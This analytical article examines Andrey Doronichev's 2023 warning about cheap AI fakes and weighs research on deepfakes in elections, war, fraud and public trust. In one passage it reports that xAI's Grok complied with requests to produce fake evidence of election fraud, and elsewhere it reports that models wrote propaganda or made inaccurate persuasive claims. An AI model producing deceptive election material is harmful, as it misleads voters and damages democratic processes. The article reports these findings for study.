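# Andrey Doronichev on deepfakes, public trust and information warfare

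## Doronichev's career and his argument about cheap fakes

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made with artificial intelligence (AI) that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Deepfakes are a type of synthetic media, which includes any image, audio, video or text that AI makes or alters, whether or not it is meant to deceive. Wilde (2025) observes in *Pyrite or Panic?* that advances in machine learning over the past decade have made deepfakes easier to produce and harder to tell from genuine recordings.

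Andrey Doronichev is a Russian-American entrepreneur who ran YouTube's mobile products and became a product director at Google. In 2022 he helped start Optic, the company behind AI or Not, a tool that estimates whether a person or a machine made an image. In 2023 he warned that convincing fakes had become so cheap to make that people might soon believe nothing they see online. His warning combines the fear that fakes will fool the public with the separate fear that a public used to fakes will stop trusting what is real.

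A cheap fake, in the sense that fits Doronichev's argument, is an AI fake that costs almost nothing to make. The phrase comes from the headline of his 2023 interview and does not appear in his quotes. Some researchers use the same phrase for fakes made by ordinary editing without AI, such as slowing a video down so that the speaker seems drunk.

### From YouTube to Optic

Doronichev grew up in the Soviet Union. In *How to Build a Startup When Everything is Against You* (2025), an episode of The Biotech Startups Podcast, he recalled queuing for four hours in a Moscow winter to buy butter. The episode also covers censorship and state control of information during his childhood. The Org's career profile, *Andrey Doronichev*, lists a master's degree from the Moscow Institute of Electronics and Mathematics and several early businesses, including a text-message service for Russian financial firms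 and an online bedding shop.

Doronichev joined Google in 2007, after selling a company. In *High-Throughput Discovery With Bioptic's Andrey Dobry*, a late 2024 podcast from Business of Biotech ("Dobry" is his nickname), he said the YouTube app began with a couple of engineers. The team launched it on Nokia phones, then Android, then Apple's App Store, and by his account it grew from no users to a billion. At Google he also led work on virtual reality, including the Cardboard viewer. He helped build online distribution, and he holds himself partly responsible for the splintering of society that followed.

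Doronichev gave different reasons for leaving Google in 2023 and 2024, each suited to the business he was running at the time. According to the interviewer's summary in Decential's *Google's Product Director Turned Web3 Founder Andrey Doronichev Warns*, the 2023 interview, he had gone into big technology companies to liberate information and left to authenticate it. In the 2024 podcast, he himself said that the industry had largely solved the problem of access to information and had started "inventing new problems to solve". He took a break, saw that machine learning was about to transform the field, and set up a small research team with a "not very clear mandate". The team knew how to build software that screens huge numbers of files quickly, and looked for an industry that needed it.

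Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Decential dates the launch of Optic to March. The interview presents the war as the event that brought Doronichev's fear of propaganda to a head. On the podcast, he said the war made him start the company and raise money earlier than he otherwise would have, because AI specialists fleeing Ukraine and Russia would need jobs.

Optic's first outside investment, an $11 million seed round, became public in July 2022 with CoinDesk's *AI-Based Startup Optic Raises $11M to Put the 'NF' in NFTs* (2022). Doronichev says the venture firm Kleiner Perkins led the round. Sber500 (2022), the start-up accelerator of the Russian bank Sberbank, says Pantera Capital co-led it and that the investors included OpenSea, a marketplace that was already using Optic's tools.

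Sources also disagree about who founded the company. Decential calls Doronichev the founder. Sber500 says Roman Doronin, who had gone through its programme with an earlier start-up, founded it and that Doronichev and the engineer Vladislav Vinogradov joined him. *Optic*, a company listing from Spain's national entrepreneurship office (Oficina Nacional de Emprendimiento), names all three men as founders. Decential was introducing an interviewee and Sber500 was promoting a graduate of its programme, which may explain why each names only one founder. Doronichev refers to "my co-founders", which fits the Spanish listing best.

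### From counterfeit NFTs to AI or Not

Optic started with a narrow problem, the sale of copied art as non-fungible tokens, or NFTs. An NFT is a unique entry on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that nobody can secretly rewrite it, and it usually stands for ownership of a digital item such as a picture. Although each entry is unique, anyone can copy an artist's work, attach a new token to the copy and sell it. Doronichev told Decential that a blockchain protects the record and "has nothing to do with the contents of the document itself".

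Optic used a similarity search to detect copies. The software turned each image into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the image looks like, and stored the vectors in an index. For each new image, it searched the index for the closest vectors. A near match with an older work suggested a copy. According to Sber500, the search also caught flipped, recoloured or distorted copies.

Doronichev said that Optic detected "millions of fake digital items per second" and that it had found over 100 million counterfeit NFTs. These figures are inconsistent, because at two million fakes a second the company would have reached its total in under a minute. The first figure makes more sense as the rate at which Optic could screen all items, genuine or fake. On the podcast he spoke of screening billions of items in minutes or hours, which is a similar rate.

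AI or Not took on a harder question, because a picture fresh from an image generator may have no original to match, so a search for copies can miss it. The tool is a detector, software that estimates from a file's content whether AI made it. Detectors sometimes miss AI-made files and sometimes label a real image, recording or video as AI-made. The second error, called a false positive, is awkward for a company that wants to defend the truth, since it gives people a reason to reject something genuine.

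The tool soon drew attention outside the NFT trade. AI or Not's *Press about us* list includes articles on fake pictures of Donald Trump and on an AI-generated scene near the Eiffel Tower that people had falsely linked to riots in France. Optic was also testing its technology with banks, which wanted to catch AI-generated driving licences when new customers uploaded them as proof of identity.

Doronichev did not stay with this work for long. In October 2023 Anatoly Kvitnitsky, a Ukrainian-American and former venture investor, took over as chief executive of AI or Not, according to Decential's *AI or Not*. Kvitnitsky wanted to use the tool against misinformation in politics and war, and said its use had risen a hundredfold since the Israel-Hamas war began. Public statements from AI or Not after that date are Kvitnitsky's, not Doronichev's, including the often-repeated claim that 20 or 30 seconds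 of audio are enough to recreate a person's voice.

Optic became a drug discovery company called Bioptic. Doronichev says that in mid-2023 he presented three lines of business to an investor: checking digital art, which had customers and revenue; detecting AI-generated content for banks, which looked promising; and searching for drug molecules, which sounded crazy. By his account, the investor told him to pick the last because it was the one that visibly excited him. The notes to The Biotech Startups Podcast's *Why Drug Discovery Takes 15 Years* (2025) describe the first line less favourably, referring to the collapse of Optic's market and the spin-out of AI or Not. Doronichev left the authenticity business less than two years after Optic's launch, just as generative AI was taking off. His later public work has mostly concerned medicine, including *Why AI is the key to democratising drug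 discovery* (Doronichev, 2024) and an appearance on The Innovators & Investors Podcast's *Driving Efficiency in Biotech Research with Andrey Doronichev of BIOPTIC* (2026).

### The argument

This account of his argument is based on a single interview, published by Decential in 2023. AI or Not's press page lists a second, on content authenticity and the future of digital media, but the Decential interview contains a complete line of reasoning, from the early promise of open platforms to a public that believes nothing.

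Doronichev's argument begins with how information is distributed. He used to think that if everyone could spread information, the world would have no dark corners left. Decential presents the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread across the Middle East and North Africa from late 2010, as proof that he was right, and adds that the technologies that had served liberation later became weapons. This observation about the past is loose because neither he nor his interviewer considers how much the platforms contributed to the uprisings compared with other causes.

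Doronichev also draws on what he saw of Russia. "I've seen how Russian society was moved by propaganda," he said, and he blamed false narratives for leading people to attack innocent people in their homes. This personal observation is good evidence that falsehoods can help a government wage a war, but it isn't evidence about AI, because the Russian state already controlled the main television channels and did not need deepfakes to spread its version of events. Doronichev concludes that AI will give almost anyone a power that used to require a state, and the rest of his case depends on this claim. One could draw the opposite lesson, that cheap fakes will add little to propaganda that already works so well.

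Doronichev said that until recently AI had mainly helped to distribute content, through the recommendation systems that choose what each user sees. Now it was starting to make the content as well, so anyone could invent a photorealistic scene and send it instantly "to the whole of humanity". His point about production was fair for still images in 2023, and Wilde, writing two years later, describes the same trend in audiovisual material generally. But he exaggerated how far such images would spread. Anyone can post a picture, but most posts reach few people, and AI does not by itself supply an audience.

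Doronichev's central argument is about cost. Earlier attempts by states to meddle in elections, he said, took thousands of people in troll farms, offices that pay staff to post under false identities. He asked his interviewer to imagine the same work done with AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023 that let a language model split a goal into tasks and complete them with little supervision. In his scenario, hundreds of thousands of such agents could write finely targeted advertisements and run campaigns aimed at vulnerable groups. The methods of Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook profiles for political targeting, would then be available to everyone.

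The troll farms were real and AI tools were visibly getting cheaper, but Doronichev's army of agents was a forecast. He described it in the present tense, though he named no campaign that had worked this way. The forecast also combines targeting with deception. Cambridge Analytica's method was about choosing whom to address, and a targeted advertisement can be perfectly true, while a deepfake can deceive without any targeting. Cheap AI might help with both, but evidence that it helps with one is not evidence that it helps with the other. And the saving in labour matters as much as he thinks only if labour was what limited influence operations. If the hard part was getting strangers to notice messages and change their minds, a campaign that sends a hundred times as many may achieve little more.

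His conclusion is also a forecast, and he hedged it. He said it "might happen" that "soon enough, we won't believe anything we see online", and he saw this as a danger if people have no way to tell truth from lies. Optic was selling a detector for that purpose, and he also hoped for provenance records, which are verifiable records of where a file came from and how it was changed. His commercial interest does not make the forecast wrong, but it gave him a reason to describe the problem as urgent and solvable by technology.

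There is also a gap between this conclusion and the steps before it. The Russians in his example believed too much, as would the targets of the automated campaigns he described, but he concluded that the public believes too little. People who trusted nothing online would be poor targets for online propaganda. Both can be true if the same person accepts whatever suits their side and dismisses the rest as fake, or if one part of the public grows credulous while another grows cynical. Doronichev did not say which he had in mind. Cheap fakes would lead to general disbelief only if people noticed the fakes, found that they could not tell them from real material, and responded by doubting everything instead of falling back on the sources they already trust.

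### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes let a liar dismiss real evidence as fake, even without a general collapse of trust. Suppose a real recording shows a politician taking a bribe. Before deepfakes, the politician would have had to explain it away. Now the politician can say that AI made it, and some listeners will think that possible. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend in their work on deepfakes in the late 2010s. They expected it to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, so even well-meant warnings could add to it.

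Doronichev does not use the term in the Decential interview, and he makes a different claim. He describes the whole public losing the ability to believe what it sees, whereas Chesney and Citron describe an opportunity for particular people who have something to hide. A liar can benefit even where fakes are rare and most people still trust most of what they watch, as long as enough of the audience wants the denial to be true. Supporting Doronichev's claim would therefore require evidence that people have become broadly less willing to believe genuine material. Chesney and Citron's claim requires only cases in which falsely calling something fake wins back support that the liar would otherwise have lost.

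## Whether cheap fakes change elections, wars and fraud

Doronichev's forecast depends on the claim that cheaper fakes will do more harm. He compared AI agents with troll farms, which he said took thousands of people. The best-documented troll farm is the Internet Research Agency of St Petersburg, whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 US presidential election. American prosecutors charged the agency in 2018 in an indictment that includes figures for its staff and budget.

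### What the troll farm's money bought

The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, alleged that the agency employed hundreds of people, more than eighty of whom worked on the project aimed at Americans by July 2016. By September 2016 the monthly budget exceeded 73 million roubles, about $1.25 million. It paid for a wider influence operation (an organised and usually concealed effort to shape what a public believes or does) with audiences in Russia and several other countries, so the American part cost less. Doronichev may have been adding several troll farms together, but "thousands" is far too high for this agency.

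Doronichev was right that writing has become cheaper. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) cites a Chinese content service that charged about $15 for a short article. At that price, ten articles a day would cost roughly $4,500 a month, while Google's Gemini model could write the same amount for 30 cents.

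However, writing was probably a small part of the troll farm's costs. Williams and colleagues put the Russian operation's peak output at almost 1,000 items a week. At $15 each, those items would have cost about $65,000 a month, or roughly 5% of the whole budget. This is a rough estimate, since many items were memes or comments and the indictment gives no separate budget for the American project. But prosecutors also described spending on graphics and data analysis departments, night shifts timed to American hours, servers in the United States, paid advertisements and rallies staged with unwitting Americans. AI agents can do much more of this work in 2026 than AutoGPT could in 2023, though building an audience is harder to automate.

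In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. Just 1% of these users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to back Donald Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the election campaign, the average user's feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

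The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their study was observational and covered only Twitter, so it does not rule out small effects or effects on Facebook, where up to 126 million users could have seen Russian content. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the charges, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, noted that the indictment did not allege any change to the election's outcome.

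### The case that production cost matters little

A false story does no harm until somebody sees it and acts on it, but AI mainly makes such stories easier to produce. Simon and Altay (2025) argue against alarm on this basis in *Don't Panic Yet*. Attention is limited, most people rely on a few familiar news sources, and the heaviest consumers of misinformation go looking for it, so additional false stories compete for the same readers. Realism also matters less than the source. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished clip from an ordinary user because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it.

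Even campaigns that can pay to reach voters struggle to persuade them. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

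To test whether the alarm about election deepfakes was justified, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every use of AI that the magazine Wired had logged in elections around the world in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the other 39 cases.

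Deceivers often needed only ordinary editing. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words, and someone else cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count by the News Literacy Project in which such fakes outnumbered AI-made ones by seven to one in the 2024 US election. Reusing old footage takes even less work, because the deceiver only has to write a false caption.

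This is a strong answer to the fear that one brilliant deepfake will swing an election, but a weaker one to Doronichev, who was worried about volume. One fake made by hand for $300 is already cheap, but 10,000 versions for different groups of voters would cost $3 million by hand and very little with AI. Simon and Altay would reply that all 10,000 still have to compete for attention. The disagreement is then about whether a tailored message persuades people much better than a general one.

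Publishing a fake also carries legal and reputational risks, which AI does not reduce. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because they want to limit these risks. Anonymous trolls have much less to lose from being caught than a consultant with a name and clients, so this restraint is weakest among the people Doronichev was most worried about.

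### Elections in 2024 and since

The predicted wave of AI deception did not overwhelm the 2024 elections. According to Government Technology, the Alan Turing Institute examined more than 100 national elections held since 2023 and identified AI interference in 19. It found no clear sign that results differed from what polls suggested. Polls are often wrong by a few points, so this comparison could reveal a large upset but could easily miss a small shift in a close race.

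Individual cases are hard to judge too. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million, but nobody has established how many people stayed home because of the calls. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* warns against exaggerating AI's effect, but also says there is too little data to conclude that it had none.

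Examples from later elections have not settled the matter. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake in the style of a television news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won easily, though the fake may still have misled some voters.

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, fakes were easy to make and lightly regulated. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that most state laws on deepfakes required political actors to disclose their use of AI but did not limit it. In August, Hendrix interviewed Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) about his team's test of the leading AI tools. The team asked chatbots for 100 prompts that would produce fake evidence of election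 fraud. Most of the chatbots refused, but xAI's Grok complied, and every image tool the team then tried made at least some deceptive material, often very convincing.

In the same test, Norden's team posed as believers and presented the chatbots with familiar conspiracy theories about elections. Somewhat reassuringly, every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning. Norden expected the false stories of 2026 to repeat those of earlier years, because people respond to what they have heard before. This fits Simon and Altay's view that demand shapes misinformation more than supply does. But the test did not measure what voters saw or believed.

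### Persuasion works better by conversation than by targeting

Experiments give little support to Doronichev's fear of targeted banner advertisements in the style of Cambridge Analytica. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

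In some conditions the model received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in others it also received details such as age, gender and party. This personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point. The average condition in the study moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for very little of the shift.

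Much of the persuasive effect came from the amount of information. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and a banner advertisement is much shorter. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

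Falsehood did not make the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. However, when the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

Other results support Doronichev. The same researchers trained a scoring model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, which raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. That made a free model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so persuasive AI is available to people without the resources of a state or a large consultancy.

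*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later supported his point about labour. It compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had researched their topics and could win cash prizes. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a follow-up, the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, and its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching disappeared. The AI's advantage came from producing a lot of relevant text very quickly, which is now cheap to do.

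Chatbots can also win support for real candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. But these people had agreed to take part in a study, whereas campaigns have to find voters who will discuss politics with a machine for several minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside the laboratory. If that limit weakens as people talk to chatbots more often, long conversations that are well informed but partly inaccurate will be a greater danger than fake pictures.

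### Ukraine and the wars that followed

In war, a single fake could in principle do great damage if soldiers acted on it before anyone corrected it. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a deepfake video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. In it, President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The video also spread on social media.

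The fake was poor, with a head that did not fit the body well and a voice that was too deep. Ukraine had also prepared for it. Two weeks earlier, the government's Centre for Strategic Communications had warned that Russia might release a fake video of Zelensky surrendering. When one appeared, Zelensky quickly posted a real video dismissing it, and Facebook and YouTube removed copies.

These things all happened together, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. The hackers had taken over a national broadcaster's website, so distribution was not the main obstacle. But the audience knew that such a video might come, had a trusted source to correct it, and could see that the army was still fighting. A more realistic face would not have removed any of those obstacles.

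AI has been more useful to propagandists for routine work. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other sites. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a slant against Ukraine and its Western supporters. They carelessly left the model's notes about its instructions in some published articles.

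After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch, and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine from before and after the change, and found no significant difference in how persuasive they were. Something else may have changed at the same time, but the result fits Doronichev's prediction that AI would let propagandists produce more propaganda without lowering its quality.

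Publishing more articles is still not the same as having more influence. The survey participants read the articles because researchers provided them. Most of the site's content, which AI helped produce, probably served to make it look like a real newspaper when it published an invented story. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one such story, that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Its spread depended on people wanting to share it and on some of them having large audiences.

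AI video has since become realistic enough to fake scenes with nobody famous in them. In late 2025, AI-made clips of Ukrainian soldiers weeping or surrendering spread on TikTok and other platforms. These are harder to rebut than the Zelensky video because the soldiers are invented, so none of them can come forward to deny the story. The clips can also suggest that morale is collapsing without making a specific claim that a government could disprove.

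During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC journalists found that the three most-viewed fake videos had drawn more than 100 million views in total. Those views are weak evidence that people believed the videos, because the total includes repeat views and views from people who scrolled past or knew the scene was fake.

People can also post fake war videos for money. Some platforms pay users for popular posts, so a video of a dramatic explosion can pay whichever side it favours. In March 2026 X announced that it would suspend payments for 90 days to users who posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without labelling them. Cheap production raises the profit from views, even if the video changes nobody's mind. But a government trying to weaken an enemy's morale needs viewers to believe the video.

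### Fraud needs only one victim

The argument about attention mostly doesn't apply to fraud, because a criminal can contact the victim directly. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, requesting a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video call that appeared to include the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million.

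The thieves had to convince only one person with access to money, and much of that person's willingness to believe them came from the company's own hierarchy. By contrast, an election campaign that wants to shift ten million voters by one percentage point has to change 100,000 votes. A fraud is profitable on average whenever the chance of success multiplied by the prize is greater than the cost of an attempt. For a prize of $25 million, an attempt that costs $250 breaks even at odds of one in 100,000.

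Most frauds would bring in far less money, so the cost of each attempt matters more. If a convincing impersonation costs $1,000, it is worth trying only on rich targets, but at $1 it is worth trying on almost anyone. This is the clearest case in which lower costs lead to greater harm, as Doronichev argues.

In official figures, AI appears to account for a real but still limited share of fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of nearly $21 billion for 2025, of which roughly $900 million, or about 4%, came from complaints that mentioned AI. The true share may be higher, because victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI. But a complaint that mentions AI does not show that the fraud would have failed without it, since criminals were stealing billions through ordinary emails from false bosses long before they could fake a video call.

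Doronichev's own business began as a response to this kind of deception. The seller of a counterfeit NFT did not have to build an audience, because buyers were already searching the marketplace, and the seller had to fool only one of them per sale. But copying a picture takes no AI, so Optic's 100 million counterfeits are evidence of what easy copying can do.

False dating profiles fit his argument better. He told Decential that dating apps could use Optic to check profile photos. A newly generated face, unlike a stolen photo, has no original for a suspicious user to find. AI may save scammers even more work in the conversation. Winning a victim's trust used to take a person weeks of messages, but a language model can write to thousands of people at once, and people on dating apps are hoping to hear from someone new.

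## Whether people stop believing real evidence

The Arup employee lost the company's money by believing a deepfake. Doronichev predicted the opposite problem when he told Decential that soon "we won't believe anything we see online".

### Three effects on belief

People may believe a fake, dismiss a real recording because it is unwelcome, or lose trust in recordings altogether. Only the last would confirm Doronichev's forecast.

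Each effect can occur without the others. The Arup employee fell for the fake call because a video call still seemed like good proof. A voter who rejects a damaging video of one candidate may believe an equally damaging video of the rival, even if both are real. Someone who has never fallen for a fake may doubt everything after reading about deepfakes. A politician caught on camera needs to deny the footage only if some people still trust video.

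Viewers' disbelief does not fully protect the person shown in a deepfake, though. *Beyond Credibility* reports that a deepfake harmed viewers' opinion of a politician even though they rated its credibility as low. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to think such videos were real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Viewers' bad feelings toward the politicians had mostly faded by the end of the week.

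### What a politician gains by crying fake

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability, in the viewer's mind, that a genuine recording is fake. If viewers think that 1 in 50 damaging recordings is fake, they start by giving a politician's denial a 2% chance of being true, compared with 20% if they think 1 in 5 is fake.

A politician's denial should raise the estimated chance that a recording is fake only if innocent politicians call recordings fake more often than guilty ones do. Suppose 20 of 100 recordings are fake, all 20 innocent politicians say so, and half of the 80 guilty ones do too. Then 20 of the 60 denials are true, or 33%. If all the guilty politicians make the claim, the share falls to 20%. This lie therefore works best when few others tell it, at least with viewers who weigh evidence impartially.

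Real viewers may not be so even-handed. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested false denials in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each experiment used real scandals over offensive or embarrassing remarks by four former politicians, two from each party. Of the participants, 11,820 read about a scandal and 3,467 watched a short video of one.

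The researchers then randomly varied the politician's response. In most of the experiments, some participants saw no response, while others read a statement calling the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and another blamed political opponents.

Both versions worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), which the researchers consider a medium effect. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the other party became less hostile.

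When the evidence was video, the denials did not raise support in three of four tests. The statement blaming opponents did raise it in the fourth, just after the November 2022 midterm elections. Partisan feeling may have been unusually strong then, and more participants knew about deepfakes. The share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% in early 2021 to 8%.

The larger effect on written stories is poor evidence about AI, because politicians could call newspaper reports false long before deepfakes existed. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues also tested a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, and found no significant difference between its effect on support and that of calling the story fake. In another experiment, a fact-check eliminated the support politicians gained by falsely calling a story fake.

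The false denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. This is only weak evidence against Doronichev's forecast, because each participant saw just one or two denials and trust was already low. Only 23% to 33% of those who saw no denial said they trusted the media.

These experiments also ended before realistic AI video became common. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026) showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, genuine footage of an American state legislator slurring a speech. Participants imagined seeing the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk, then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

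The politicians who lied scored between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 7 for leadership ability, against about 3 for those who apologised. Participants who read the lie were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated. This suggests that false denials can work against video. But an apology also confirms the drunkenness, and no group saw the politician stay silent, so some of the gap may exist because confessing lowered the politicians' scores. The researchers attributed only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gap to the belief that the video was manipulated.

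Grohmann and colleagues found no direct effect on trust in the media either. People who thought the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less, but they may have distrusted the media before they saw the video.

### Twitter during the invasion of Ukraine

In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023), Twomey, Ching and colleagues studied how people talked about deepfakes outside an experiment. They searched Twitter for posts from 2022 that contained the word "deepfake" and mentioned Zelensky, Putin or Ukraine. They removed spam and posts that only linked to news, and kept the remaining 1,231 tweets in English, German and French.

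In 85 of these tweets, fear of deepfakes had made the writer trust footage from the war less. Writers called real material fake in another 60, and correctly identified a deepfake in 11. Many of the false accusations concerned a video in which Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone because of a flaw in the recording. Some people took the video as proof that he was ill or in hiding. In 21 tweets, the writer called the entire war a deepfake.

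The researchers found almost nobody who believed a deepfake, but their search would have missed such people, because anyone who took the fake Zelensky video for a real surrender would have had no reason to write "deepfake". The search also missed everyone who watched real footage without doubting it. The 85 distrustful tweets are about 7% of a sample in which everyone was already discussing deepfakes, so they don't show what share of the public felt the same way.

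Twomey and colleagues also left out Russian and Ukrainian tweets, for ethical and practical reasons, so their data cannot show how deepfakes affected the Russian public, the group Doronichev was worried about. They could not always tell a joke from a sincere conspiracy theory, or rule out posts by trolls. And they had no comparable sample from before deepfakes, so people who called real news a deepfake may already have distrusted the news.

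### Whether warnings make people doubt real media

Ukraine's early warning about a fake surrender probably helped reduce the effect of the Zelensky video, but such warnings can also spread doubt. Ukraine's government published its own computer-generated videos to win sympathy abroad, and in 15 of the sampled tweets, people expressed distrust of other Ukrainian footage as a result. Twomey and colleagues advise governments that depend on public trust not to use deepfakes in their messages.

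A warning can make people better at telling real from fake, or it can make them call more things fake. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) call the first effect truth discrimination and the second deception bias. The distinction matters because a person who calls everything fake will catch every fake. In an earlier study that Twomey and colleagues cite, training helped people spot deepfakes but made them 9% worse at recognising real media. In a feed of 95 real videos and 5 fakes, wrongly rejecting another 9% of the real ones would mean losing eight or nine real videos, more than the total number of fakes.

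*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites two studies in which warnings made viewers more sceptical of both real and fake videos. But *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that short, simple lessons improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in the real ones. Loss of trust is therefore a risk of badly designed warnings, but people can be taught about fakes without it.

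Seeing AI videos may have a similar effect, even when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) divided 100 people into two groups. One watched videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated, and the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched further videos, all made by people. The group that started with AI videos doubted the later ones more and felt less confident in its judgments.

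Discovering a deception can also reduce people's trust. *After Deception* describes an experiment with 951 Germans, some of whom learned that the audio or video they had just encountered was a deepfake. These participants then found media less credible, whatever the format, but those who had received real material did not.

These two experiments offer the best support for Doronichev's forecast because they show doubt spreading from fakes to other material. However, they measured changes within a single study, not over months of ordinary use, and people can have more doubts and still believe most of what they see. Some extra doubt is also reasonable, since anyone who has just watched convincing AI videos knows that such videos exist. Doubt does the most harm to people who have no good way to show that their evidence is real.

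### A real man accused of being AI-made

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes the case of Saeed Ismail, who was 22 when the war displaced him from northern Gaza and who went online to raise money to feed his family. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because a blanket in one of his pictures had garbled English words embroidered on it.

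The blanket was real, and cheap textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration. But garbled writing was also a well-known flaw of AI images, so Ismail's accusers may have thought they were being careful. He spent hours arguing that he existed. Posting more pictures could not prove it, because sceptics could call those fake too, and a potential donor who was merely unsure could give to somebody else.

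In his case, strangers applied a rule for spotting fakes and got it wrong, whereas the usual liar's dividend requires a guilty person trying to escape blame. Alimardani and Rigot chose their examples to show the harm such accusations do, so the article is not evidence of how often they happen. Alimardani also works for WITNESS, an organisation that defends video evidence of human rights abuses.

### Who vouches for a recording

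Doronichev's fear assumes that people could once trust a recording by looking at it. *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025) draws on the long history of fakery in audiovisual media. In it, Wilde, who worked on Russia policy at the US National Security Council, argues for better institutional backstops, meaning people and organisations that can vouch for a recording when its content alone cannot show whether it is real.

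Photographers staged and retouched pictures long before computers, yet photographs remained useful. A witness could say where a picture came from, a newspaper risked its reputation by printing it, and a court could punish someone who lied about it. If trust in photographs always depended partly on these checks, better fakes won't necessarily destroy that trust.

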